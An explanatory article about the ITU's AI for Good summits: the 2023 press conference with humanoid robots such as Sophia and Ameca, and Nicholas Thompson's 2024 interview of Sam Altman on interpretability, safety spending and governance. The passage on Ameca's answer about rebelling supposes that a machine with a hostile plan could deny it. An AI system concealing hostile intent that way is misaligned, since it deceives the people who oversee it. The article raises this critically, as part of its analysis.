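# The AI for Good summits of 2023 and 2024: the robot press conference, the Sam Altman interview and public attention

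## The AI for Good summit and the nine robots invited in 2023

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has organised the AI for Good summit on the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Two events at the summit were not typical of the agency's work. In July 2023 the ITU presented nine humanoid robots to reporters in Geneva, and in May 2024 the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, by video link.

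The ITU is older than the UN, and Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023) traces it to the International Telegraph Union of 1865. Its work is mostly technical. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and its members agree on the standards that let telephone, internet and broadcasting networks connect. Its members are 193 states and, uniquely in the UN system, more than 900 companies, universities and other organisations.

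### What the summit does

The declared aim of AI for Good is to find practical uses of AI that speed progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN members set for 2030 and which cover poverty, health, climate and other matters. The summit is also meant to introduce developers to officials and companies that could spread their work. In the ITU (2023) press release of 1 February that opened the year's publicity, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin called the summit "the UN's primary platform for AI". Forty UN agencies are partners, and the Swiss government co-convenes it. Entry in 2023 was free and open to everyone. The "diamond" sponsors were the company Immersion4 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the "gold" sponsors were Monash University's Data Futures Institute and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, and the "networking" sponsors were the electronics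 firm Rohde & Schwarz and the robot maker Kuka.

The programme that AI for Good published for 6 July 2023 included a keynote by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, on AI for climate, hunger and health, along with talks on drones that place sensors in forests and on a cheap electric robot for small farms. Five start-ups were to pitch in a final. Officials from the partner agencies had a two-hour, invitation-only roundtable with researchers and with executives from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A beatboxer performed with software trained on his own voice. Kuka and the Monash institute, both sponsors, had speaking slots.

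Some of this leads to lasting work, mostly on standards. After the 2017 summit, the ITU set up a focus group on machine learning for 5G networks. A focus group is a temporary body that studies what a standard would have to cover, which the ITU calls "pre-standardization". The agency's regular study groups then draft and adopt the standard. One study group adopted several standards based on the 5G group's work. The 2018 summit led to a similar focus group on AI for health, run jointly with the World Health Organization, and the 2023 programme included the launch of its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health.

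AI for Good is an open conference without negotiations, and it cannot make binding decisions. The ITU's member states make treaty law elsewhere, at the World Radiocommunication Conferences, where they revise the rules on radio frequencies. According to *Working together for a better AI future*, the ITU's own account of the 2023 meeting, participants suggested a registry of AI applications, a global observatory on AI and new institutions to oversee the technology. The account reports no decision on any of these ideas.

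The summits of 2017, 2018 and 2019 took place in Geneva. When the pandemic came, the ITU moved the summit online and turned it into a year-round series of sessions, with participants from 183 countries. The summit returned to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2023 for its first in-person meeting in four years. In November 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. As a result, far more people had an opinion about AI than in 2019.

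### Announcing a robot press conference

The ITU's publicity changed between February and April. In its February release, the ITU promised eight "humanoid social robots", built to look like people and hold conversations, and more than 20 specialised machines for jobs such as firefighting and farming. It named the eight as Sophia, Grace, Desdemona, Nadine, Ai-Da, Geminoid, 4NE-1 and Beomni. It did not mention a press conference or ChatGPT.

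On 11 April the ITU (2023) sent the media an advisory whose headline put the robot press conference ahead of the rest of the two-day summit. Nine robots and their creators would take reporters' questions on 7 July, in what the agency called the first event of its kind in the world. The number of other robots on display had grown to over 40. Generative AI had become a key theme, which the ITU attributed to the "recent surge in public interest" that had followed ChatGPT and similar tools. By the opening day, UN News' *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place* put the number of robots attending at more than 50.

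The ninth humanoid, new in April, was Ameca, from the British company Engineered Arts. Of the nine, it has the clearest public record of using a large language model. The ITU introduced almost all of them with superlatives ("the world's most advanced humanoid healthcare robot", "first ultra-realistic robot artist") that read like the makers' own brochures, and offered no test or comparison to support them.

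Sophia was already familiar to the UN. In October 2017 the robot, made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong, held a short conversation with the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed. Later that month the Saudi government announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was granting Sophia citizenship. Its inventor, David Hanson, said the news surprised him. Nextgov took the grant to mean that Sophia has all the rights of a human being in Saudi Arabia, but commentators at the time were less sure. They asked whether a citizen robot could vote or marry, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt for the conference. In November 2017 the UN Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific, which made it the first non-human to hold a UN title. The ITU's 2023 releases called it an "Innovation Ambassador" instead.

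A UN body had used a talking robot to attract attention before. Ben Goertzel, a former chief scientist at Hanson Robotics who presented both Grace and Desdemona in 2023, has acknowledged that this works because a smiling robot face makes an audience feel that human-level AI may be near.

### How a conversational robot produces an answer

A robot of this kind runs several separate programs in sequence, and Ameca is the best example because its maker has described most of them. A microphone picks up the question, and speech-recognition software turns the sound into a line of text. Much is lost in this step, and Engineered Arts' *Have we cracked AI?* acknowledges that sarcasm, tone of voice and context remain hard to interpret. The software passes on a misheard word as if the reporter had said it, and it can mistake a stray remark from somebody else in the room for a question.

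The text then goes to whatever supplies the answer, which for Ameca was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020 that generates a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Developers commonly put a description of a character before the question so that the continuation sounds like, say, a friendly robot or a rock singer. The wording of the question also affects the answer. John Breeden, who covered the event for Nextgov, pointed out that models of this sort tend to agree with opinions built into a question.

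According to a post republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, an online text-to-speech service turned Ameca's text into spoken audio and a timed series of "visemes", the mouth shapes that match each sound. Motors in the face then moved the lips in time with the audio. For a demonstration in several languages, Engineered Arts used voices from Amazon's Polly service and software from the translation company DeepL to detect which language a person was speaking, according to IoT World Today's *ChatGPT Gives Humanoid Robot Ability to Speak in Multiple Languages*. Engineered Arts also tried the newer GPT-4 and found that it took much longer, which made Ameca seem less responsive.

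Will Jackson, the head of Engineered Arts, told Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*, that the model needed about two seconds to process a question and assemble a sentence. His engineers programmed Ameca to break eye contact and look up to the left while it waited, so that people would not think it had frozen. The glance serves as a loading symbol and carries no information about the question or the answer.

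A robot's answers can also come from two other sources. A developer can write them in advance, and the software then picks the stored line that best fits the words it has recognised. Or a person can speak through a tele-operated robot, controlling it remotely, wholly or in part. The audience sees a moving face in either case. Engineered Arts also sells software for tele-operation, called TinMan, and tells visitors that if they had a good conversation with one of its robots, they may have been talking to a human. Jackson told Taylor that Ameca's answers in Geneva came from GPT-3.

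### The nine robots and how each was controlled

Shortly before the summit, the ITU published Timoshenko's *Exploring the potential of humanoid robots for social good*, which introduces the nine robots in more detail. It covers their makers and purposes well but gives little detail about how the robots produce their words.

| Robot | Maker | Stated purpose | Control in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameca | Engineered Arts, UK | A platform for developing AI | Speech recognition, GPT-3 and synthetic speech; a human can also speak through it |
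| Sophia | Hanson Robotics, Hong Kong | Conversation and recognising individual people | A neural network for speech and faces; source of the answers not stated |
| Grace | Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET | Help and company for elderly and disabled people | Not stated |
| Desdemona | Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET | Singing with the Jam Galaxy Band | Not stated |
| Nadine | Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, University of Geneva | Company and assistance, with a memory for individual users | Not stated |
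| Ai-Da | Aidan Meller, UK | Making art | Machine learning and human guidance for the art; speech not stated |
| Geminoid HI-2 | Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories, Japan | A double of its maker, suited to remote lectures | "Tele-operated", according to Timoshenko |
| 4NE-1 | Neura Robotics | Working alongside people, for example in manufacturing | Responds to voice and gesture; source of any spoken answers not stated |
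| Beomni | Beyond Imagination | General tasks, including healthcare | "AI-powered", but also a means for people to work remotely; the division is not stated |

Two robots in the table don't fit well with how the moderator, Chris Cartwright, introduced the panel. In footage catalogued by the UN's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), he called the whole panel "AI enabled", but a heading in the ITU's own article describes Geminoid HI-2 as tele-operated. Beomni seems to be a mixed case, since it lets a person do skilled work from the other side of the world and so needs that person to operate it. Remote control is a respectable line of research, and Geminoid's resemblance to Professor Ishiguro makes most sense if Ishiguro can speak through it. But a reporter who relied only on the introduction would have had no reason to ask whether a person or a machine was answering.

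The method is uncertain for most of the others. In 2018, Sophia's software combined scripts, a chat program and a reasoning system called OpenCog, and experts who reviewed the published part of its code described it as a "chatbot with a face". Hanson Robotics may well have added a language model by 2023. Taylor and the Gulf Times both reported that many of the nine robots had recently received generative AI, but neither named any besides Ameca.

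The ITU afterwards described the session as "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". The Associated Press was more cautious, reporting that the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers, and that the documentation for some of the robots mentions preprogrammed responses. Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit* quotes this report alongside a transcript of the 40-minute recording. The ITU and Associated Press accounts are partly compatible, because a robot can answer an unrehearsed question with a stored line. The transcript shows that some of the listening was live. When asked about destroying jobs, Nadine began by denying that it sings, which looks like a speech-recognition error, though this is little evidence of where the rest of the sentence came from.

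### Who was on stage

The nine robots that appeared on the day differed slightly from the nine in the advisory. An Agence France-Presse photo caption in the South China Morning Post's *AI robots could run the world better than humans* names Sophia, Ai-Da, Desdemona, Grace, Geminoid HI-2 and Mika, which the ITU had not announced. Captions in the Gulf Times add Ameca and Nadine, and describe Mika as a "CEO female robot". Mika is another Hanson Robotics product. A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP presents it as the "AI CEO" of the company Dictador, a role with no obvious connection to the SDGs.

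That makes eight robots, and the captions do not identify the ninth. They mention neither 4NE-1 nor Beomni, so at least one of those two was missing from the panel if Cartwright's count was right. He was not entirely sure of it. He announced eight robots, then corrected himself to nine and explained that there was "an extra one". Mika would fit that description, but Cartwright did not say which robot he meant.

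Slashdot could attribute answers to only six of the robots: Sophia, Ameca, Grace, Nadine, Desdemona and Ai-Da. The transcript has no lines from Geminoid HI-2, the only robot that the ITU had clearly labelled as tele-operated.

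## The robot press conference and how it was reported

The ITU scheduled the press conference for noon on 7 July 2023, the summit's last day, in a basement room at the conference centre. Only accredited reporters could attend, and the agency had invited them to meet the robots and their developers two days earlier. Maruccia, in *A creepy collective of nine AI robots showcased at UN news conference*, put the audience at "hundreds" of reporters in the room and online. The session lasted about 40 minutes.

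Many of the makers sat or stood beside their robots and introduced them before reporters asked questions. The organisers had told the reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and warned that any delays would come from the internet connection and not from the robots. GPT-3 needed about two seconds to produce each of Ameca's answers, so the connection can only be part of the explanation. Rich Stanton called the excuse "smoke-and-mirrors" in PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up*.

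The first interruption came during the opening remarks by the moderator, Chris Cartwright. According to the transcript on Slashdot, he was explaining that the event would showcase the capabilities of robotics when one of the robots said, "I'm sorry. I don't understand." Cartwright added that the event would perhaps show the limitations too.

### Leadership and a leading question

Early on, a reporter asked whether humanoid robots might govern more effectively than people, "especially considering the numerous disastrous decisions" that human leaders had made. Sophia answered that robots could "lead with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders", since they lack human biases and emotions and can process large amounts of data quickly. David Hanson, its creator, disagreed. He said that all of Sophia's data comes from people, so it will contain human biases even if developers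 try to remove them. He then asked whether the best decisions might come from humans and AI cooperating. Sophia now answered that the two could "create an effective synergy".

John Breeden, writing for Nextgov, blamed the reporter's question for Sophia's answer. The question's last clause condemned human leaders, and an answer in favour of robots fits with that. Breeden based his explanation on his experience with ChatGPT and similar systems and gave no details of Sophia's software, so it remains a good guess. Somebody could have tested it on the spot by asking again without the last clause, or with some praise for human leaders, but nobody did.

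Hanson's question was just as leading, though Breeden does not say so. It presented cooperation as the right answer, and Sophia gave that answer. His objection had no visible effect, because Sophia still said that AI would supply "unbiased data", which Hanson had just said it could not do. A person who had changed their mind would probably have dropped that claim. The exchange looks more like software picking up the last suggestion it received, although a stored line about teamwork would also fit the transcript. Under either explanation, the answers are not evidence that Sophia has an opinion about government or that robots would govern well.

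### Misheard words

A Reuters reporter asked the robots when they expected their "big moment" and whether they would soon "hit the mainstream", with lots of them on the planet. Ameca's answer began sensibly, but then it said that it was a friendly robot with "no hitting involved". It then said "And as for luck", stopped mid-sentence and slowly lowered its arm.

Nobody had mentioned luck. The speech-recognition software may have misheard "lots" as "luck" and garbled the phrase about the mainstream, leaving the language model with a question about hitting somebody. Or the model may have received the right words and produced a bad joke. Sophia used the idiom correctly when answering the same question, so at least one robot on stage could handle the wording. When Cartwright returned to Ameca a few minutes later, it gave a fluent answer that predicted "thousands of robots just like me". The slip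 is evidence that the system was unreliable, but neither the slip nor the reassurance is good evidence of the robot's intentions, violent or friendly.

Nadine's mistake came after a reporter from Qatar asked whether the robots would destroy human beings and, in particular, millions of jobs. Cartwright put only the question about jobs to Nadine, which responded by introducing its creator, Professor Nadia Magnenat Thalmann. She repeated the question, and Nadine answered, "No, I don't sing, but I can help with jobs."

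Nadine then gave the session's most careful statement about employment, saying that AI can create new jobs while also replacing some existing ones. Grace, the next to answer, said it would not replace any existing jobs. Ben Goertzel, who was presenting Grace, asked if it was sure, and it said yes. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since Grace was talking about itself and Nadine about AI in general. But the reports by the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and the German broadcaster DW all quote Grace and leave out Nadine, so their readers got only the reassurance. Grace could not guarantee it, because hospital managers will decide whether to buy robots instead of hiring nurses.

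### The question about rebellion

The reporter from Qatar also asked the last question and needed four attempts to finish it. Ameca interrupted the first with "What do you mean?", the second by asking what kind of future the reporter had in mind, and the third with a greeting and an offer of help. Ameca had also interrupted an Al Jazeera reporter earlier. One likely cause is that the software mistook each short pause for the end of the question and sent the fragment to the language model. Stanton suspected that certain phrases were triggering the robots.

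The full question was whether Ameca intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca answered that it wasn't sure why anyone would think so, that "my creator has been nothing but kind to me", and that it was very happy with its current situation. Its creator, Will Jackson, was sitting next to it. As Cartwright tried to end the session, Ameca told him there was no need to apologise.

Some coverage treated this as a display of attitude, including the headline of Business Insider's *An AI robot gave a side-eye and dodged the question* (2023). Stanton joked that he had "never been so concerned about the word 'current'". The glance was the programmed cue that fills the wait for GPT-3's response. Jackson told Taylor that people probably took it for side-eye because this desktop version of Ameca stood low, so it was still making eye contact as it looked up.

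Jackson also told Taylor that language models "do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad". He sells the robot and has an interest in calming people down. But the robot's denial is uninformative whether or not his general claim is true, because a machine with a hostile plan and a machine with no plans could both produce it. Ameca's output had included the same point earlier. When the Al Jazeera reporter asked how people could know that it wouldn't lie, the answer was that no one could ever know for sure, followed by a promise to be honest. To find out whether a robot could harm its maker, an engineer would look at what its motors can do and which software controls them, and would test how it behaves.

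The robots' statements about feelings have the same weakness. An Italian reporter asked Desdemona and Ai-Da what they felt when they performed or painted. Desdemona described "a wild and electrifying feeling". Ai-Da said that it had no feelings and was not conscious, then contradicted this by saying it was glad it could not suffer. Each answer suits the character that the developers had created, a rock star for Desdemona and a reflective artist for Ai-Da.

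### The dispute over scripting

The ITU's word "unscripted" is easy to believe of the reporters' questions, but there is reason to doubt it of the robots' answers. The organisers were silent on the matter, and AP's report, published by KSAT as *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions* (2023), noted that a team of writers supplies some of Sophia's lines, according to Hanson Robotics' website.

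Hanson Robotics' website supports this. Its profile of the robot, *Sophia*, describes a "hybrid" mode that combines words generated by the software, lines from the writers and some human steering. According to the company's *FAQs*, Sophia gives prepared speeches using a script and AI output that a technician moderates, while most conversations run on an open dialogue system without a script. Two employees, one of them the operator, normally travel with the robot. The company also has a "character writing manager" who works on Sophia's personality and helps to develop the dialogue system, so a writer can influence even an answer that the software composes on the spot.

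A press conference is more like a conversation than a speech, which supports the ITU's description. But these pages describe Sophia in general, so they don't show which mode the company used in Geneva.

The transcript suggests that the robots may have produced their answers in different ways. The errors by Ameca and Nadine suggest that their software was responding live, since a writer probably wouldn't have prepared the remark about luck. Ai-Da's answers look more like stored text. When Cartwright invited it to talk about its big moment, it gave a short speech about art and destruction that began "Art is what we feel when we are in the moment", as if the software had matched a ready-made passage to the word "moment". Three of Desdemona's four answers contain a line about making the world or the universe a playground, which could be a stock phrase or the output of a language model that followed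 its character description too closely. A log of the input each robot's software received, the text it generated and anything an operator typed or selected would show how the answers were produced.

Reuters was less cautious than AP. In the version The Korea Times printed as *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans*, it reported that many of the robots had the "latest versions of generative AI" and had surprised even their inventors with sophisticated answers, but it named none of these inventors. The only language model a maker has confirmed, Ameca's GPT-3, was three years old at the time.

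### How the news reports differed

AP published at least two versions of its story. The British newspaper The Independent had the first on its website by 14:32 local time on the day of the press conference, as *Robots take questions at Geneva press conference* (2023), and the American station 9News ran the same text as *Humanoid robots say they could be better leaders*. This version began by reporting that robots had "told reporters" that they could be more efficient leaders, would not take anyone's job and did not intend to rebel. It included Hanson's objection but attributed it to "a human member of the panel", and it did not address whether the robots' answers were scripted.

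The later version is on KSAT's site, where the web address still contains the old headline. The new headline and opening sentence make the UN agency the actor, presenting the robots. The robots "vocalized strong statements" instead of having "told" reporters things, and Grace, previously "the world's most advanced humanoid health care robot", became simply a health care robot. AP also added a warning that people might have written the robots' answers. These were improvements, but in making them the editors cut the quoted exchanges and Hanson's objection, so readers of this version didn't learn that Sophia's own maker had contradicted it on stage.

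Reuters reported that Sophia had "revised its statement after its creator disagreed", but did not give his reason. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), which drew on AP and the German agency dpa, gave the creator's reason but omitted the name.

The UN's video service did worse than any of them, even though it had the ITU's own footage. Its three-minute film inserts a shot of a journalist asking a question between Sophia's two answers, and the written summary presents the second answer as a reply to a question about Sophia's interaction with humans. Both omit Hanson's intervention, which was probably the most instructive moment of the session. Agence France-Presse (AFP) also appears to have left it out of its text. The National (2023), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, ran Sophia's two answers together as if nobody had spoken in between. It also quoted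 a sentence from Sophia about AI "enhancing our abilities rather than replacing us" that is not in Slashdot's transcript.

| Report | How the headline presents the event | Hanson's objection | Warning about scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP's first version, in The Independent and 9News | Robots "say they could be better leaders" | Yes, without his name | No |
| AP's later version, on KSAT | A UN agency "rolls out human-looking robots" | No | Yes |
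| Reuters, in The Korea Times | Robots "say they won't steal jobs" | The disagreement, without the reason | No |
| DW | "Robots reassure humans" | Yes, without his name | No |
| UN video service | A label for the footage, with no claim | No | No |

Most of these headlines use verbs that suit a spokesperson. The South China Morning Post's headline opened "AI robots could run the world better than humans". The public can hold a company to its spokesperson's promise of no job losses, but Grace's promise did not bind SingularityNET or Hanson Robotics, and Goertzel's question suggests that he was not ready to vouch for it himself.

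Critical reports could mislead as well. Stanton called Desdemona's speech about an "AI revolution" the most chilling answer of the day and presented it as a response to a question about regulation. In the transcript, the speech follows a question from Desdemona's own presenter, who had already set a tone of revolutionary enthusiasm by asking when the robot would spread its "message of beneficial AGI" to every human on the planet. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

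### A stunt or public education

Stanton's article has "press stunt" in its headline, and one Slashdot reader was "really really tired of these AI stunts". Another reader had a more useful complaint: they wanted a panel of the AI companies' current and future clients, who could explain what they meant to use the technology for and on whom. Reporters at the event put most of their questions about jobs and regulation to the robots, but those questions need answers from people who make decisions.

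An academic objection concerns deception. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which does not discuss the Geneva event, names Sophia as an example of humanoid robotics that can lead people to attribute more intellectual or emotional significance to a machine than it deserves. Hanson Robotics gives some grounds for this concern on its website. In a text written in Sophia's voice, the company claims that the robot has emotions of its own and possibly "a rudimentary form of consciousness", shortly before conceding that no AI is nearly as smart as a human.

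The National called the event a "significant step in enabling public discussion about AI's future". Breeden hoped it would be one of the first steps in getting people to talk about the subject. A Slashdot reader was not impressed but thought it would be informative for anyone who had only seen robots in films. Hanson Robotics makes a similar case for Sophia in general, saying that the character's existence provokes debate about the ethics of AI.

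The case that the press conference was educational is reasonable for people who watched all 40 minutes. They saw the interruptions and sudden silences, and heard Hanson explain where bias comes from. The case is much weaker for people who saw a clip or a headline, and one local newscaster's reaction was "I'm terrified by all of this". The news agencies could have helped by asking an outside expert to comment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a book on the problem of controlling AI, was on the ITU's list of confirmed speakers for the same summit. The AP, Reuters and DW reports do not quote him, and none includes an independent researcher's comment on the robots' answers. The ITU could have handed out a page stating which software each robot used and whether a person could speak through the robot.

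### The governance proposals

An AFP reporter asked the robots whether their capabilities should be regulated globally, even if this limited their potential. Desdemona answered that it did not believe in limitations. Ai-Da's answer favoured some regulation and cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google and warned about AI. Reuters and The National linked the answer to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called for regulation at the summit. Reuters reported these "mixed responses" in the second sentence of its article. Slashdot's editor wondered whether programs that only synthesise sentences can agree or disagree.

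People at the summit also made proposals, including the registry of AI applications and the global observatory that the ITU listed afterwards. The registry would cover new and "anticipated" applications, which implies that developers would have to disclose some systems before releasing them. Participants also suggested creating new institutions and using the expertise in existing ones. Diplomats based in Geneva wanted a governance framework or guidelines that could keep up with the technology. The ITU planned to work with other UN agencies on a roadmap for AI development. It noted that developing countries would need technical and policy help, at a time when 2.7 billion people were still offline.

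Neither version of AP's story mentions the registry or the observatory, and neither do the Reuters and DW reports. The omission is understandable, because the stories were about the press conference and the proposals contained little detail. The ITU did not say who had made them, who would run the registry or whether registration would be compulsory. The agency's own priorities were similar to the reporters'. It began its account of the summit with Ameca's remark about hitting, tidied to leave out the luck and the breakdown, and mentioned the registry ten paragraphs later.

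## Sam Altman's interview at the 2024 summit

Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Sam Altman late in the afternoon of 30 May 2024. Thompson was on stage in Geneva and Altman was on a screen. Earlier that month, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike had resigned. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI safe once it became more capable than people, and Leike said OpenAI was letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". Then the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that a new ChatGPT voice sounded "eerily similar" to hers, although she had turned down Altman's request to use her voice. AP covered both disputes in its report on the interview, and SHOOTonline carries the full report.

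Two days before the interview, OpenAI announced that it was training a successor to GPT-4 and setting up a safety committee (Capelouto, 2024, *OpenAI forms safety council led by Sam Altman and trains GPT-4 successor*). The next day, The Atlantic signed a product and content deal with OpenAI. AP told its readers about the deal, but Thompson does not mention it in the transcript. He still asked hard questions, though he did not challenge several weak answers.

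Thompson began one part of the interview by checking that Altman, who was on a screen, was real. Following suggestions from GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model, he asked about very recent news and requested an awkward movement. Altman didn't know what had just happened to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but he knew that Salesforce's earnings were in the news. Thompson also had him raise one hand while touching his nose with the other. Reporters at the robot press conference a year earlier had no comparable way to find out who or what was answering them.

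The fullest record is Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Its transcript is machine-generated and contains some mistakes. It gives Altman's closing advice as "don't assume that we're gonna ask them to cut off here", but he almost certainly said "asymptote off", since he had argued earlier that the models were not close to a limit. The quotations of his most disputed answers are fairly reliable, because AP's reporters quoted them in the same words.

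### The rest of the 2024 programme

The day before the main summit, the ITU held what it called the UN's first AI Governance Day. It expected ministers and regulators from more than 70 governments to attend (ITU, 2024). An ITU survey from early 2024 found that 85% of its member states had no AI regulations or policies (ITU, *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024*, 2024).

Princess Beatrice of the United Kingdom spoke just before Altman. Other speakers that day included Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and the technology analyst Azeem Azhar. UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent a video message. Thompson also interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who took part remotely, in ITU's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*.

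Many of the demonstrations were about disability. Luís Oliveira, who can no longer speak because of the nerve disease ALS, addressed the audience from Lisbon. A headband picked up electrical signals from his muscles, a language model helped turn them into sentences, and an OpenAI voice model spoke them in a copy of his own voice. It was a good use of the kind of technology Johansson was complaining about, and unlike her, Oliveira had agreed to it.

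The main announcements concerned standards and money. The ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission agreed to work together on AI standards, including standards for deepfake detection and watermarks. A watermark is an "invisible signature" that shows whether software generated or altered a picture or recording, as the ITU's Frederic Werner explained in UNOG Newsroom's *AI For Good Summit 2024* (2024). Existing watermarks did not work across different technologies, according to Bogdan-Martin (2024) in *Closing remarks*. The three bodies announced a plan to fix this but did not yet have a standard to publish.

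The ITU also launched the AI for Good Impact Initiative, with just over $2 million, to connect developers with people who need their tools. In a separate campaign, seven organisations had pledged more than $1.7 billion for using AI to bring more people online. The ITU's 2024 report on the summit describes most of this at length and quotes Harris and Princess Beatrice, but it never mentions Altman.

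### Interpretability and the next model

Thompson's first safety question drew on an interview Altman had given a year earlier to Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. Altman had said then that he would worry much less about AI if researchers could understand what happens inside a model. They could then let it teach chemistry but remove its ability to help with a chemical weapon, instead of relying on a surface-level filter. Thompson asked whether OpenAI had solved this problem, the subject of interpretability research.

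"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. He thought interpretability could become one part of a package of methods for making models safe and checking that they are. He cited recent progress at Anthropic, a competitor, where researchers had found a pattern inside their model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

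Thompson followed up by asking whether OpenAI's lack of understanding of what is happening in its models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but people know that he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. Altman added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

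The comparison with Thompson's brain has some merit. Airlines let pilots fly on the basis of training, tests and past flights, without scanning their brains. But people also have long experience of other humans, whose brains work in roughly the same way, and this helps them predict how a pilot will behave in an emergency that no test covered. They have no such experience with a new kind of model. Later in the interview, Altman himself called it a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans and said he tries to see them as an "alien intelligence". If he is right, the comparison is much weaker.

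Altman's answer also described models OpenAI had already released, although Thompson had asked about future, more powerful ones. Altman had just predicted that the next model would be "hugely better in some areas" and would do things that people had not expected to be possible. He could reasonably have replied that OpenAI could test the new model before releasing it, but he did not say what tests it would have to pass or what result would stop a release. Thompson joked about his wife not understanding his brain and moved on.

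### Harris's proposal to match spending

That morning, according to Thompson, Harris had proposed from the same stage that companies spend a million dollars on safety for every million they spend making their models more powerful. Omoro reports in *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit* that Harris also cited a 30-to-1 gap between people publishing papers on AI capabilities and people publishing on safety. Harris blamed the race between companies to deploy new systems first.

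Altman said of the proposal, "I don't know what that means." Much of the work on GPT-4 made the model do what users want while keeping it within limits, and he saw no clear way to classify that work as capability or safety. He compared it to designing an aircraft that has to reach its destination without crashing. He conceded that this was a "bad recent example", presumably because a panel had blown out of a Boeing 737 in flight that January.

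Safety spending can be hard to separate from product spending, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control. A company could therefore meet Harris's target by relabelling half of its product work as safety. But some safety work is easy to identify. Altman listed alignment research, safety systems and monitoring in his next answer, and OpenAI could add up what it spends on those. The company had also promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power in July 2023, which would make no sense if nobody could tell safety work from other work.

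The aircraft comparison doesn't help Altman much either. Engineers build safety into the whole design, but a regulator outside the company still has to certify the aircraft before it carries passengers. A fixed spending ratio is probably too crude, since it counts money spent on bad safety research the same as money spent on good research. Altman's objection is sound against the ratio, but it doesn't answer Harris's underlying complaint that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety.

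### The departures from OpenAI

Thompson then took up the aircraft comparison. He said that Sutskever and Leike had left and that everybody in the hall was on Altman's plane, and he asked Altman to convince them that the wing wouldn't fall off.

Altman asked the audience to judge OpenAI by its actions. He said that a few years earlier people had doubted that anyone could make systems like OpenAI's safe, and that hundreds of millions of people now used them. He added that OpenAI had recently shut down several influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. He also said that moving the Superalignment team closer to other researchers would be "a very positive development". AP described the team as "disbanded".

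This was relevant evidence about the products OpenAI had on the market. But Leike was criticizing the company's priorities, and the team he and Sutskever led worked on safety for AI that nobody had built yet. A good safety record with GPT-4 is weak evidence that OpenAI is doing enough of that work. Altman did not dispute Leike's account, and Thompson did not press him.

### Voices and machines that seem human

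Many of AI's harms seem to come from its ability to imitate people, so Thompson asked why OpenAI kept making its products more human. Altman distinguished systems that are easy for humans to use from systems that pretend to be human. OpenAI had chosen not to give ChatGPT a human name, for instance. It had also tried versions that never said "I", but these tended to frustrate users. Altman was open to a beep that would identify an artificial voice. He also thought that the world should prefer humanoid robots to other shapes.

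OpenAI had said that it picked five voices by audition and only afterwards asked Johansson to be a sixth. Thompson asked why the company would want a sixth voice that sounded so much like one of the five. Altman replied, "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be," apologised for the confusion, and said he wasn't sure what else to say. He thus denied copying her voice, which Thompson had not explicitly alleged, but did not explain why OpenAI had approached her after choosing the other five.

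### Rules for the long term

Thompson asked which proposed regulations would help society adapt to AI and which would do harm. Altman did not give an example of either. He thought the current debate was mostly right to focus on short-term issues such as elections. Thompson then asked whether any existing framework, such as the one for nuclear weapons, would be a useful model for the long term.

Altman again named none and defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models and learning from their use. He said society "does not work on a whiteboard in theory". He argued that people change how they live when a technology arrives, that the technology changes in response, and that a plan drawn up in advance would miss both changes.

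This is a sensible argument against designing a whole new social contract at once. It holds only if mistakes are small enough for people to notice and correct before the next release. That is usually true of a misleading chatbot, but may not be true of a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Altman had also been more definite in May 2023, when he, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He did not repeat the idea to an audience from the UN system in Geneva, or say why he had dropped it.

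### Who controls OpenAI

Eight years earlier, Altman had told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Without something like that, he said, he would wonder why the company's leaders got to decide what happened to him. Thompson read this out and asked what he thought now. Altman said he still liked the idea but probably shouldn't say more. The audience laughed when Thompson asked him to "say a little bit more," and Altman declined, saying, "I will pass. I'm sorry."

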